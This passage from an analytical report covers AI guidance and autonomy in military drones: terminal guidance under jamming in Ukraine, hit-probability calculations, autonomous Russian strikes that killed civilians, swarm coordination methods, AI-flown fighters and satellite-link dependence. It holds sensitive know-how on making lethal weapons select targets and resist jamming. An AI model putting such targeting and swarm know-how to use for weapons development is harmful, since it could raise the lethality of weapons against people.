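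Once the pilot has marked a target on the screen, one program tracks it while another flies the drone. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that does this for about $50 to $100. The pilot may still be able to adjust the approach while the radio link works, but if jamming cuts it, the drone continues without the pilot. Bondar said in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

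Many attacks fail in this short stretch. Russian units protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone that has locked on to its target from a kilometre away no longer needs its pilot when it enters that zone. Software on the drone also avoids the lag in the video signal, which can be two or three seconds. In that time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres, so a pilot would be steering towards a place the truck has already left.

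Terminal guidance helps much less if jamming cuts the link before anyone has seen the target. Some drones can hold their height, speed and direction until they leave the jammed area and the pilot takes over again. If the link never returns, the drone can attack only by using its own software to find and select a target, which would make it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Heavy jamming therefore pushes armies towards autonomous weapons even if they would prefer to keep a person in the loop.

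Russia's V2U went through this change within months. Ukrainian forces found modems in the V2Us they intercepted in June and July 2025, so an operator could probably still reach them. The V2Us they recovered in October and November had no communication equipment. These drones had no operator link to jam, but the Russian operator also could not call off an attack.

### What accuracy means

A weapon's accuracy is how close it lands to the point its user aimed at. The usual measure is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the shots land. If a missile has a CEP of 10 metres, about 50 out of 100 will land within 10 metres of the aim point.

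Whether a shot destroys the target also depends on the lethal radius, R, the distance at which the warhead is still powerful enough. This varies with the target, since an explosion that wrecks a truck may leave a bunker intact. If the misses scatter around the aim point in a bell curve, equally in all directions, the chance that one shot lands close enough is:

P(hit) = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R and CEP are equal, the exponent is 1 and the chance of a hit is 50 per cent, as the definition of CEP requires. Halving the CEP raises the exponent to 4, which reduces the chance of a miss to ½ to the fourth power, or one in sixteen. The table lists the results for a lethal radius of 10 metres and the number of weapons needed for at least a 90 per cent chance of a hit.

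| CEP | Chance that one weapon hits | Weapons for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 16% | 14 |
| 10 m | 50% | 4 |
| 7 m | 76% | 2 |
| 5 m | 94% | 1 |
| 2.5 m | Almost 100% | 1 |

The last column comes from a second formula. If each weapon hits with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n weapons miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that probability below 10 per cent, a commander needs 15 weapons at a hit rate of 15 per cent, but only two at 75 per cent.

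Going from 15 per cent to 75 per cent saves 13 weapons per target. Going from there to a perfect weapon saves only one more, reducing the number needed from two to one. If narrow AI has really brought the first improvement, it has already provided most of the gain that better guidance can offer, at least against targets of this kind.

The same formula explains why armies have put so much effort into accuracy. Doubling R has the same effect as halving the CEP, but the radius of a blast grows only with roughly the cube root of the mass of explosive. Doubling the radius takes about eight times as much explosive, which a small drone cannot lift.

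Accuracy has more room to improve when the aim point is small. Suppose a light warhead has to strike within half a metre of one part of an armoured vehicle. It succeeds about 3 per cent of the time with a CEP of 2.5 metres, and 50 per cent of the time with a CEP of half a metre. Bondar's interviewees in 2025 spoke of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone would probably hit the tank but not necessarily where the armour was weakest. Further gains in precision could therefore make small drones much more destructive against armour.

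The calculation also assumes that weapons miss independently, which is often false. Fifteen drones that fly into the same fog or carry the same wrong coordinates may all miss. CEP describes only weapons that complete their approach, whereas a hit rate in the field includes every weapon launched, even those that crash or lose their link on the way. In Ukraine, lost links and pilot errors account for many misses.

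### Hit rates in Ukraine

The figures of 15 and 75 per cent are the midpoints of ranges that Bondar published in March 2025. She found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Units could often succeed with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are now out of date, but they are still the clearest public estimate of how much terminal guidance can help.

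These figures came from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems. Nobody ran a controlled trial in which pilots attacked the same targets with and without the software. The two sets of figures are consistent, since eight drones with a 15 per cent hit rate have a 73 per cent chance of at least one hit, about the same as a single drone with a 75 per cent hit rate. But the same people may have supplied both sets, so this consistency is weak confirmation.

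The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that small, cheap attack drones usually succeeded in only 10 to 15 per cent of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots usually managed 30 to 50 per cent. A pilot with a 40 per cent hit rate needs five drones for a 90 per cent chance of a hit, so the software saves that pilot three drones rather than thirteen. The software helps beginners most, and soldiers can learn to use its autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, which is valuable to an army short of people.

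Few drones had such software at the time. Of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, Bondar could identify only 10,000 with AI guidance, or about half of one per cent, though she said the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025. Breaking Defense called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems too high. If half of the drones became four times as likely to hit and the rest stayed the same, the same number of drones would score 2.5 times as many hits.

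### The doubts of 2025

Three months after Bondar's report, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, published a much more sceptical one. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw". He said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away and that the software had trouble following moving ones.

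The best-known failure was the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that can circle over an area before it attacks). Russia had presented it as able to lock on to targets by itself. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Software that follows shapes and contrast can make this mistake if something else in the picture becomes a better match than the target.

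Bondar's report, however, gave an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions. The difference may come partly from the equipment, because the manufacturer was describing the cheap cameras on small quadcopters and said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances. The companies that spoke to Bondar may also have been describing their best results, and the manufacturer ordinary ones.

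Meanwhile both armies got around jamming without AI by connecting each drone to its operator with a long, thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands instead of radio. A person keeps control until impact and can recognise the target better than the early software could. But the cable is heavy and limits the drone to attacks at fairly short distances.

### What has changed since

AI guidance is no longer rare. Bondar reported in April 2026 that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya had basic AI functions. The Molniya-2, a simple drone with a simple tracker, had overtaken the more sophisticated Lancet in launches by September 2025, when Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and roughly 400 Lancets.

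*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article in the defence publication Janes, reported that Ukraine had used that many Hornets in three months. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and most of the strikes used AI for guidance and targeting. Even if "most" means just over half, Ukraine made more than 5,000 AI-guided attacks that summer. The numbers come from one unnamed defence source, who gave no hit rate. They address the doubt about scale, but no independent source has checked Bondar's estimate of accuracy.

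The Lancet has also improved, though nobody outside Russia can be sure by how much. Its maker, ZALA Aero, has reportedly given it better sensors and retrained its software on more images. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on an AI aid that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. The company also claims hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones. Video of a hit doesn't show whether a person or software was steering, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such attack told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

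People still do much of the steering when drones attack important targets. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone was reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. In 2025 it flew parts of its route by itself, but an operator mainly controlled the final approach. Its crews received mission plans of 15 to 20 pages. In September 2026, a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones flew pre-programmed routes, while some that attacked high-value targets remained under active control. Flying a set route autonomously is much easier than selecting a target, and reports about "autonomous drones" often don't distinguish between the two.

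### Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer first reported the strike in the New York Times, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators had sent the drone towards the station, but its software selected the target near the end of the flight. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

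Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone was fully autonomous because it had cameras but no antenna for an operator's signals. Meduza (2026) notes that they also examined other Molniyas that had struck the city. This physical evidence is stronger than video, since a missing antenna rules out remote control by radio. The claim that these were the first such deaths is less certain. Three months earlier, Bondar had written that Russia was still using the V2U, which also selects its own targets, despite civilian casualties.

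The attack also shows that an army does not need a leading AI industry to build a dangerous autonomous weapon. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) points out that Russia reached this stage by concentrating on narrow uses of AI while lagging behind in frontier models. The drone carried a small commercial computer that Nvidia does not sell in Russia but that resellers can supply, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

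In December Russia used the same approach against Kyiv on a larger scale. Drones with autonomous guidance struck the city on 2 December, and one jet-powered drone damaged a car park beside the National Opera and the German embassy opposite. The next day another hit a shopping centre and killed at least four people. According to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Vlasti, the Financial Times reported that Russia was increasingly using AI target detection over the capital to get around jamming.

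Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelenskyy, says that when these drones are jammed, the standard program keeps looking for a target until the fuel runs out, while another version strikes wherever it can. He also says that electronic warfare cannot bring them down or redirect them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Jamming may still save the building the Russians wanted to hit, but the drone may then explode in the next street.

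Analysts give different reasons for why Russia attacks in daylight, when drones are easier to shoot down. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst cited by Kryzhanivska, counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over Kyiv by day within 48 hours. He believes Russia is using the city to calibrate its optical guidance, and that videos posted by residents help it see where the drones landed. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, sees a political change. Until September Russia had rarely struck the government and embassy district by day, and it now seems more willing to risk killing foreign diplomats. Both explanations could be true, but if Lee is right, more hits in the centre would not necessarily mean that the guidance has improved.

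Russian long-range drones have become more accurate partly because human operators can now steer them, not only because of AI. The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, originally flew to fixed coordinates. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia began in 2025 to fit the drones with radios that relay signals from one drone to the next, so that a distant operator can watch live video and steer. Moroziuk (2026), in *Very difficult to defeat*, reported that Russia was using such networks for precision strikes on Kyiv. Because the Geran's cameras can serve either a human pilot or a computer, investigators often cannot tell which one found the target unless they recover the electronics.

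### Missiles have less time

A small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre to its target. A cruise missile at 880 kilometres an hour takes four seconds, and a ballistic missile's warhead falling at two kilometres a second takes half a second. A faster weapon has less time to recognise its target and correct its course, so missile designers try to do as much of both as possible before the final approach.

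Against fixed targets, better recognition would add little. Modern cruise missiles usually land within several metres of the aim point, and their warheads are many times larger than a small drone's. If a missile has a CEP of 5 metres and a lethal radius of 20 metres, the formula already gives an almost 100 per cent chance of destroying the target, so better steering by AGI could barely improve on it.

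Moving targets are harder to hit. A ship sailing at 30 knots travels about nine kilometres in ten minutes, so a missile fired from far away has to search for it on arrival. Anti-ship missiles have used radar to do this for decades. Radar can find a large ship on open water, but the missile also has to recognise which ship is the aircraft carrier and which is a nearby tanker. Mobile missile launchers present the same problem on land, where there are many more vehicles to confuse them with. AI could help missiles most against these moving targets, especially if the first sighting is old by the time the missile arrives.

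The difference between missiles and drones is also shrinking. The Geran-4, which Russia introduced in 2026, has a jet engine and a top speed of about 500 kilometres an hour, and the Geran-5 is shaped more like a cruise missile than like the original Shahed. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that the Geran-4 can detect and strike targets by itself. If that is correct, a fairly cheap weapon now combines the speed of a slow missile with a kind of target selection that most older missiles lacked.

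### What general intelligence would add

A general model could use the whole scene to identify an object. It might infer from the lack of tracks in the mud that a tank is probably a decoy, or recognize that the vehicle beside a launcher is a school bus. Narrow software trained on pictures of tanks isn't trained to use these clues. Developers can add them one at a time by retraining the software, as Ukrainian engineers already do when the enemy changes its camouflage. But a general model might cope with a trick that nobody had foreseen.

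Some failures that look like a lack of intelligence have simpler remedies than AGI. The drone in Zaporizhzhia could not get around a building. Software that maps obstacles and plans a path between them has existed for years on civilian drones such as Skydio's, and it would be a less expensive solution than AGI.

Changing the plan in flight is a better example of what AGI could do. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a fuel truck to delay an armoured unit, but the truck has gone when the drone arrives. Narrow software can search for another truck or give up. An AGI that knew the mission's purpose could recognise that destroying a pump at the depot would delay the unit just as well. It could also recognise that the unit had already refuelled, so the attack was now pointless, and bring the drone back to report what it had seen.

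Whether a more intelligent drone behaved more carefully would depend on its instructions. If it lost its target over Kyiv, it could fly on to empty ground and crash there. Today's software could probably do a rough version of this if Russia wanted it to. If a government is content for its drones to hit any building in a city, making them more intelligent would not make them more humane.

General intelligence could also catch wrong target data at the last moment. In Minab, both Tomahawks hit the site that the planners had chosen. A missile with a camera and an AGI on board might have recognised that the site was a school and turned away, but only if its owner had allowed it to refuse a target. An enemy who learned of that permission could exploit it by disguising military sites as civilian ones, for example by painting a playground on an ammunition depot.

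An onboard model would also have only a few seconds to decide. Before a launch, staff at headquarters have much more time and can run a much larger model, so a check at that stage would give most of the benefit at less risk. It would miss only changes since the last picture, such as a bus that had just parked beside the target.

### What limits a cleverer weapon

A general model small enough for a drone's computer still reacts more slowly than a tracker built for a single job. If the model takes one second to examine a picture, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in that time, and a Geran-4 at full speed travels almost 140. A sensible design would let the general model choose the target from a distance and leave the last few hundred metres to narrow software, so the final approach would work much as it does now.

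The sensor also limits guidance. In the image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a width of 640 pixels, a seven-metre tank one kilometre away is about four pixels long. No model, however intelligent it is, can reliably tell a real tank from a wooden one with so little information. A better camera would help but costs more, and a zoom lens would help but shows less of the surroundings. Fog, snow and darkness also remove information that software cannot restore. Heat and radar sensors can replace some of it, but they add weight and have blind spots.

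The size of a drone's warhead limits the damage it can do, however accurately it is steered. A drone with a three-kilogram warhead may hit a concrete bridge exactly where its operator wanted and leave it standing. The same drone can stop a truck on the bridge, so better judgement might partly make up for a small warhead by choosing targets that a small explosion can destroy.

Greater accuracy can make wrong coordinates more harmful. If the target is 30 metres from the recorded position and the lethal radius is 10 metres, an inaccurate weapon may hit it by luck. A weapon with a CEP of 2.5 metres will almost certainly miss it and strike whatever is at the recorded position. Terminal guidance can correct such an error only if it recognises the real target nearby. If the record is for the wrong building, as in Minab, there may be no real target to find.

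Finally, a weapon has to survive long enough to use its guidance. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, says the country now shoots down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If one drone in five gets through and 75 per cent of those hit their targets, 15 per cent of all the drones launched succeed. Perfect guidance would raise that to 20 per cent. If Ukraine could shoot down only 60 per cent, the success rate would double from 15 to 30 per cent with no improvement in guidance. An attacker with AGI might therefore gain more by using it to get drones past the defences, for instance by coordinating many of them at once, than by improving each drone's guidance.

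## Coordinating many drones at once

A state that builds drones by the million also needs people to fly them. Petraeus and Flanagan (2026), in *The Autonomous Battlefield*, estimate that about 200,000 remote-controlled drones take off every month in the war in Ukraine. That is more than 6,000 a day, and each one occupies at least one trained person for its whole flight. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, Zelenskyy said it had used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators.

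A swarm would need far fewer people because its drones coordinate with one another, so one commander can give an order to the whole group. Drones launched together are a swarm only if they keep coordinating after take-off. Russia has sent hundreds of Gerans against Ukraine in a single night, but they are not a swarm if each drone just follows its own planned route.

A pilot steers one drone by watching its video, while the commander of a group sets the goal, the area and the limits, and then deals with whatever the software cannot settle. Requiring a person to approve every attack limits the size of the group. If each approval takes 30 seconds and ten drones reach their targets together, the tenth has to circle for four and a half minutes before its turn. Better coordination makes this delay worse because more requests for approval arrive at the same moment.

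### What the drones have to agree on

Suppose a commander orders a group of drones to attack the trucks at a fuel depot. The drones first need a common list of targets, though each sees only part of the depot. If their position estimates are off by 50 metres, one truck seen by two drones may appear on the list twice, and two trucks parked side by side may appear as one. Software matches sightings to trucks by comparing where, when and from what angle each sighting was made.

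The group then has to assign enough drones to each truck without assigning too many. It may also help if the drones arrive together, before the drivers can react. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone 15 kilometres away takes nine minutes and one 10 kilometres away takes six, so the nearer drone has to leave three minutes later.

Finally, the group has to carry on after losses. If a drone crashes, another should take over its target. The others usually detect a loss when a drone stops sending its regular signal, but a jammed drone also goes silent. The group may therefore send a second drone to a target that the first is about to hit, or leave a target alone because it treats a crashed drone as still flying.

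### Ten drones and five targets

A simple calculation illustrates how much coordination can help. Suppose ten drones attack five trucks, and each drone picks a truck at random without knowing what the others have picked. Each drone has a 4/5 chance of not picking a particular truck, so the chance that none of the ten picks it is (4/5)¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. On average, 0.54 of the five trucks go unattacked, and at least one goes unattacked in 48 per cent of such attacks. If software assigns two drones to each truck, every truck is attacked.

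The table adds the number of trucks destroyed if each drone has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the truck it attacks.

| How the drones choose | Trucks attacked, on average | Trucks destroyed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All pick the same truck | 1 | 1.0 |
| Each picks at random | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Software assigns two to each truck | 5 | 3.8 |
| They attack one by one, and each picks a truck that is still intact | 5 | 4.4 |

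The outcome in the first row is a real danger because identical drones do not choose targets at random. If all ten see the same scene and follow the same rule, such as attacking the largest vehicle, they may all dive at the same truck.

The method in the last row gives the best result because no drone wastes its warhead on a wreck. The drones may not even need radios if each one can recognise which trucks earlier drones have destroyed. But the attack takes longer, and the other trucks may drive away after the first explosion.

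Coordination is most valuable when drones are scarce. If five drones each choose one of five trucks at random, they leave an average of 1.6 trucks untargeted. With twenty drones, that average falls to 0.06. An attacker with plenty of cheap drones can therefore make up for poor coordination by sending more.

### Central and local control

Under central control, one computer collects reports from every drone, plans for the whole group and sends each drone its orders. The computer can find a better plan than any single drone could, and a person can supervise everything from one place. But central control needs a working link to every drone, and sending video from 100 drones at 2 megabits per second each takes 200 megabits per second. If each drone interprets its own video and sends a 100-byte summary every second, the total falls to 0.08 megabits per second. Summaries get through more easily,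 but they can omit important details. For example, a summary might read "truck, 90 per cent certain" without mentioning the red cross on the truck's roof.

Under local control, the drones divide the work among themselves. One common method resembles an auction, in which each drone broadcasts how easily it could reach each target and the best-placed drone takes it. The radio links are short, which makes them harder to jam. Other things being equal, a signal from 100 metres away arrives 10,000 times stronger than one from 10 kilometres away. But the group has only the information its members collect. If the group splits in two, both halves may attack the same target.

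If jamming cuts the link to headquarters, a centrally controlled group receives no new orders, and its drones can only finish their last task, circle or go home. A locally controlled group can still share targets. If jamming also cuts the links between drones, each drone in either group has to follow its last instructions or choose its own actions, which leads to duplicate attacks.

A mixed system can avoid some of these problems. Headquarters gives each group an area and a purpose, the group divides up the targets, and each drone has a fallback plan for when it is alone. Armies adopted a similar compromise, called mission command, long before drones. Senior officers set the objective and local units decide how to achieve it.

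*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, predicts that AI will probably not lead to either a single AI general directing everything from the centre or swarms making all their own decisions. This is because the main constraint is information, not the ability to think. As ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the reasoning, forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not. AI makes both more capable without removing that difference.

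The argument depends on how well the communication links work. Against an enemy with little ability to jam them, headquarters may see almost everything the drones see, and leaders will be tempted to interfere. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* warns that command could become too centralised, because new technology already lets political leaders direct small battles in real time. Against a strong enemy, the links and the headquarters would be among the first targets. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* considers large central staffs vulnerable because China plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. The RAND finding is therefore most convincing for a war between equals.

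China might choose a different balance. Some Chinese military writers want AI to give front-line commanders more freedom, but RAND researcher Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga said in Breaking Defense (2024) that it was too early to tell whether the leadership took such ideas seriously. A government that distrusts its junior officers might instead use the same software to control them more closely.

### Autonomy from launch

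Many drones in Ukraine become autonomous only when jamming cuts their link. Petraeus and his co-author expect a bigger change, which they call autonomy from launch. These weapons would carry out a mission by themselves from the start, and people would monitor them and could redirect or recall them while the links worked. The weapons would have to coordinate with others in their formation, respond to changes and choose among actions the commander had authorised in advance, so a cruise missile that flies a set route to a fixed point would not qualify.

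They wrote in March 2026 that this existed "only in fledgling form". There were thousands of drones that could find and strike targets without continuous control, but millions of remote-controlled ones, so their share was well under one per cent. That share has probably grown since, because Ukraine reportedly used thousands of AI-guided Hornets over the summer. But these figures count individual drones, not formations, and a thousand drones that each find their own target may behave like the ten that chose at random.

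The best-known attack by an all-uncrewed force in Ukraine also depended on human coordination. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground vehicles that laid and cleared mines and opened fire, while drones watched and bombed from above. No soldier took part on the ground in the first assault, and infantry later occupied the position. The pilots sat in separate places, watched shared video and timed the machines' actions themselves. The machines did not communicate with each other.

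If drones operated autonomously from launch, commanders would do much of their work in the hours before the attack. Petraeus and Flanagan give the example of an order that lets a formation strike armoured vehicles moving inside a certain corridor, but requires a person's confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The order would also need time limits, conditions for abandoning the attack and instructions for unexpected events. If the communications link is down, nobody can confirm a strike near a hospital or school, so the commander has to decide beforehand whether the drones may strike without confirmation.

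The two authors predict that the side that waits for human approval will lose. That is plausible when jamming makes approval impossible or when seconds matter, as in defence against missiles. It is less convincing for an attack on a fuel depot, where a ten-minute delay is unlikely to matter. Their complaint about organisation is easier to support. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 and delivered hundreds, and in March the American armed forces had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations. The Autonomous Warfare Command announced in September may fill that gap, but it has no working capability yet.

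### Swarms in tests and in combat

The number of drones per person differs enormously between demonstrations and war.

| Event | Setting | Drones | People directing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian attack on bomber bases, June 2025 | Combat | 117 | About 117 |
| Ukrainian attacks with Swarmer software, 2025 | Combat | Usually 3 | 3 |
| American DARPA exercise, 2021 | Test | 130 real, 30 simulated | 1 |
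| Chinese military university, January 2026 | Demonstration | More than 200 | 1 |

Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer has provided one of the clearest examples of drone swarms in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used it more than a hundred times, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. Such a mission took three people instead of nine. That helps an army short of soldiers, but it is much less than one commander controlling a hundred drones. Other users had flown up to eight drones together, and the company had tested 25.

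Russia has tried something similar with the V2U, the drone that selects its own targets. Beskrestnov reported in 2025 that V2Us flew in groups and had coloured markings on their wings, apparently so that they could recognise one another by camera. If so, they could coordinate to some extent without a radio signal that could be jammed. Outsiders can more easily see that drones are flying together than tell whether they are dividing up targets.

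In the Chinese demonstration, the state broadcaster CCTV presented a soldier who could control more than 200 drones, and said the drones could keep coordinating under electronic interference. In December 2025, China also flew the Jiu Tian, a large jet-powered drone that Chinese media say can release about 100 smaller ones. These programmes are part of what the Chinese military calls "intelligentization", the integration of AI into its operations, which RAND (2026) describes as a top priority of Xi Jinping. China has not fought a war with such swarms, and a broadcast cannot show how many of the 200 drones would still be working together after an enemy had jammed and shot at them.

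China may have an advantage even without swarms. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) concluded that if China invaded Taiwan, its large and varied drone fleet would put it in a better position to use drones than Taiwan or the United States. Part of the reason was distance, which better coordination would not change. American drones would have to fly much further and would cost more.

### Combat aircraft flown by AI

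A single fighter aircraft poses a different problem because it has to manoeuvre against an opponent who reacts within seconds. In a 2020 DARPA contest, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to get from its sensors.

The next tests used real aircraft. In September 2023, AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the fights. DARPA did not publish who won. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI agent from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E in practice fights at long range, where modern air battles usually begin. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

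Air forces mainly want this software for uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters. The US Air Force's two prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. The service's early plans assumed about two uncrewed aircraft for each crewed fighter. A pilot who is also fighting has little attention to spare, and these aircraft cost far too much to lose hundreds of them.

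Australia and Boeing tested such a team in December 2025. A crewed fighter, a crewed command aircraft and an uncrewed MQ-28 shared what they saw. The fighter found and tracked a target drone, and the MQ-28 used the shared data to move into position. The command aircraft's crew authorised the attack, and the MQ-28 destroyed the target with a missile. The target did not shoot back, and nobody jammed the data links. AI can evidently fly a fighter and help it cooperate with others, but there is no public evidence that it has won an air battle in war.

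### When someone else controls the network

The company that supplies a drone's link can cut it, just as an enemy can. Ukraine steers many drones over Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. On 14 October 2026, Beskrestnov reported that the terminals on Ukrainian drones now worked only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that the armed forces had received no warning and that a number of missions failed.

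The speed limit mattered most for interceptors, the drones that Ukraine crashes into Russian attack drones. Interceptors that flew faster than the limit lost contact with their operators. Cook (2026) reported in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their previous speed. The top speed of Russia's Geran-4 is three times the limit. Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August.

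Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 24 October that Starlink's speed restrictions had been lifted (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*). They were back by 12 November, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026), but SpaceX denied that any restriction was in place and blamed a technical problem. Later that month, service returned to normal over Ukrainian-held territory but not over occupied land. Zelenskyy said that interceptors could still catch jet-powered drones on the Ukrainian side, but often too late to protect power stations (Charter 97, 2026, *SpaceX Partly Lifts Starlink Restrictions for Ukraine*).

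Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for the limits. Musk has said that the US government decides how Ukraine may use Starshield, and Washington had not commented by mid-November. When asked who was behind the limits, Zelenskyy answered, "Technically SpaceX, politically - I don't know" (Goncharova, 2026, *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*). The Ukrainians who describe the effects want the limits lifted, but soldiers, operators and officials describe the same problem.

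A supplier can do more damage by changing its satellite service than most jammers can, because the change can affect every terminal across a front at once and the user has no quick remedy. A jammer covers only one area, and troops can avoid or destroy it. Drones that steer themselves would be less exposed to such changes. An interceptor that could find its target with its own sensors would not need the satellite during the chase, although someone would still have to tell it where to look.

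AGI could create a second dependence of the same kind. If a state rented its AGI from a foreign company through the cloud, the company or its government could slow it down, restrict it or switch it off during a war. A state could avoid this by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, but it would need enough computers of its own and might have to accept a weaker model.

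### What AGI would add

AGI would do little to improve how drones are assigned to targets. There are about 9.8 million ways to assign ten drones to five trucks, and an ordinary computer can check them all in seconds. With 100 drones and 50 targets, the number of combinations has about 170 digits, but existing software can find good plans without checking each one. An AGI might improve those plans by a few per cent, but it could not make batteries last longer or push more data through a jammed link.

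An AGI could help more with deciding what the group should do. Existing software needs a list of targets with a value for each, whereas an AGI told to delay an armoured column until morning could redeploy the whole group. If a bridge on the column's route had already collapsed, the AGI might keep half the drones back and send the rest to watch the next crossing. It could also combine machines with very different abilities, for example sending a ground vehicle to clear mines while aircraft distracted the defenders. In the assault near Kharkiv, human pilots and planners did that work.

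This flexibility would reduce the need for orders to cover every situation, but it would also make the group harder to predict. A commander can test whether software obeys a 500-metre rule around a hospital, but it is much harder to test how an AGI will interpret "delay the column" in a situation that nobody imagined. It would probably be sensible to let the AGI plan freely within fixed limits that separate, simpler software enforces.

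General intelligence could also help a swarm catch errors. Jules Hurst, in a collection published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that a narrow algorithm lacks the context to recognize a mistake and stop repeating it. In a swarm, one drone's mistake can spread to the rest. If the first of ten drones reports a wooden decoy as a missile launcher, the software may send the other nine to attack it. An AGI might notice that the "launcher" did not burn and call off the remaining drones. But if every drone ran a copy of the same model, they might all mistake the decoy for a launcher, so their agreement would not prove that the target was real.

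Even with an AGI at headquarters, jamming would leave each group of drones with only its small onboard models and the last plan it received. Those models might predict quite well what headquarters would want, but the group could not receive news of a ceasefire that had begun ten minutes earlier.

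## Numbers, quality and the cost of attack and defence

Even a well-coordinated group of drones may lose to a larger group or one with better machines. Officers and analysts have argued for generations over whether numbers or quality matter more. Removing the pilot affects this argument because it changes what an aircraft costs to build, maintain and lose.

### What an air force saves without pilots

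A crewed fighter carries a cockpit, an ejection seat and life support, whose weight requires a larger engine and more fuel. Its pilot trains for years and must keep flying in peacetime to stay in practice, which wears out the aircraft. Flight software needs no practice flights, and engineers can copy it to a thousand aircraft for little more than the cost of one copy. According to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND study by Burdette and colleagues, an air force could treat aircraft flown by software more like missiles, storing them for years and testing them occasionally.

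Losses also become easier to bear, because no crew is killed or captured when an uncrewed aircraft crashes, and its replacement needs no new pilot. A commander can send uncrewed aircraft on a mission from which few are likely to return, as long as the force can afford to replace them.

Removing the pilot saves a limited amount, because engines, radars and missiles cost about the same in crewed and uncrewed aircraft. RAND estimated that China's crewed J-20 stealth fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American jet drone. Part of that difference comes from the robotic fighter's simpler design, and a robotic J-20 with the same sensors and engines would save much less. The attack drones at the front in Ukraine are cheap mainly because they are small.

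Cheap drones have still changed how armies fight. In his introduction to *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025), edited by Jones and Daniels, the historian Eliot Cohen writes that Ukraine had a few hundred drones at the start of the full-scale war and now makes millions a year. He argues that this change in quantity became a change in quality, because drones are now so common over the front that they have paralysed vehicle movement.

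None of these savings requires AGI, since narrow AI can already fly an aircraft. AGI might save more by reducing the staff needed on the ground, since a large uncrewed force still needs many supervisors if its software cannot handle unexpected situations.

### Lanchester's square law

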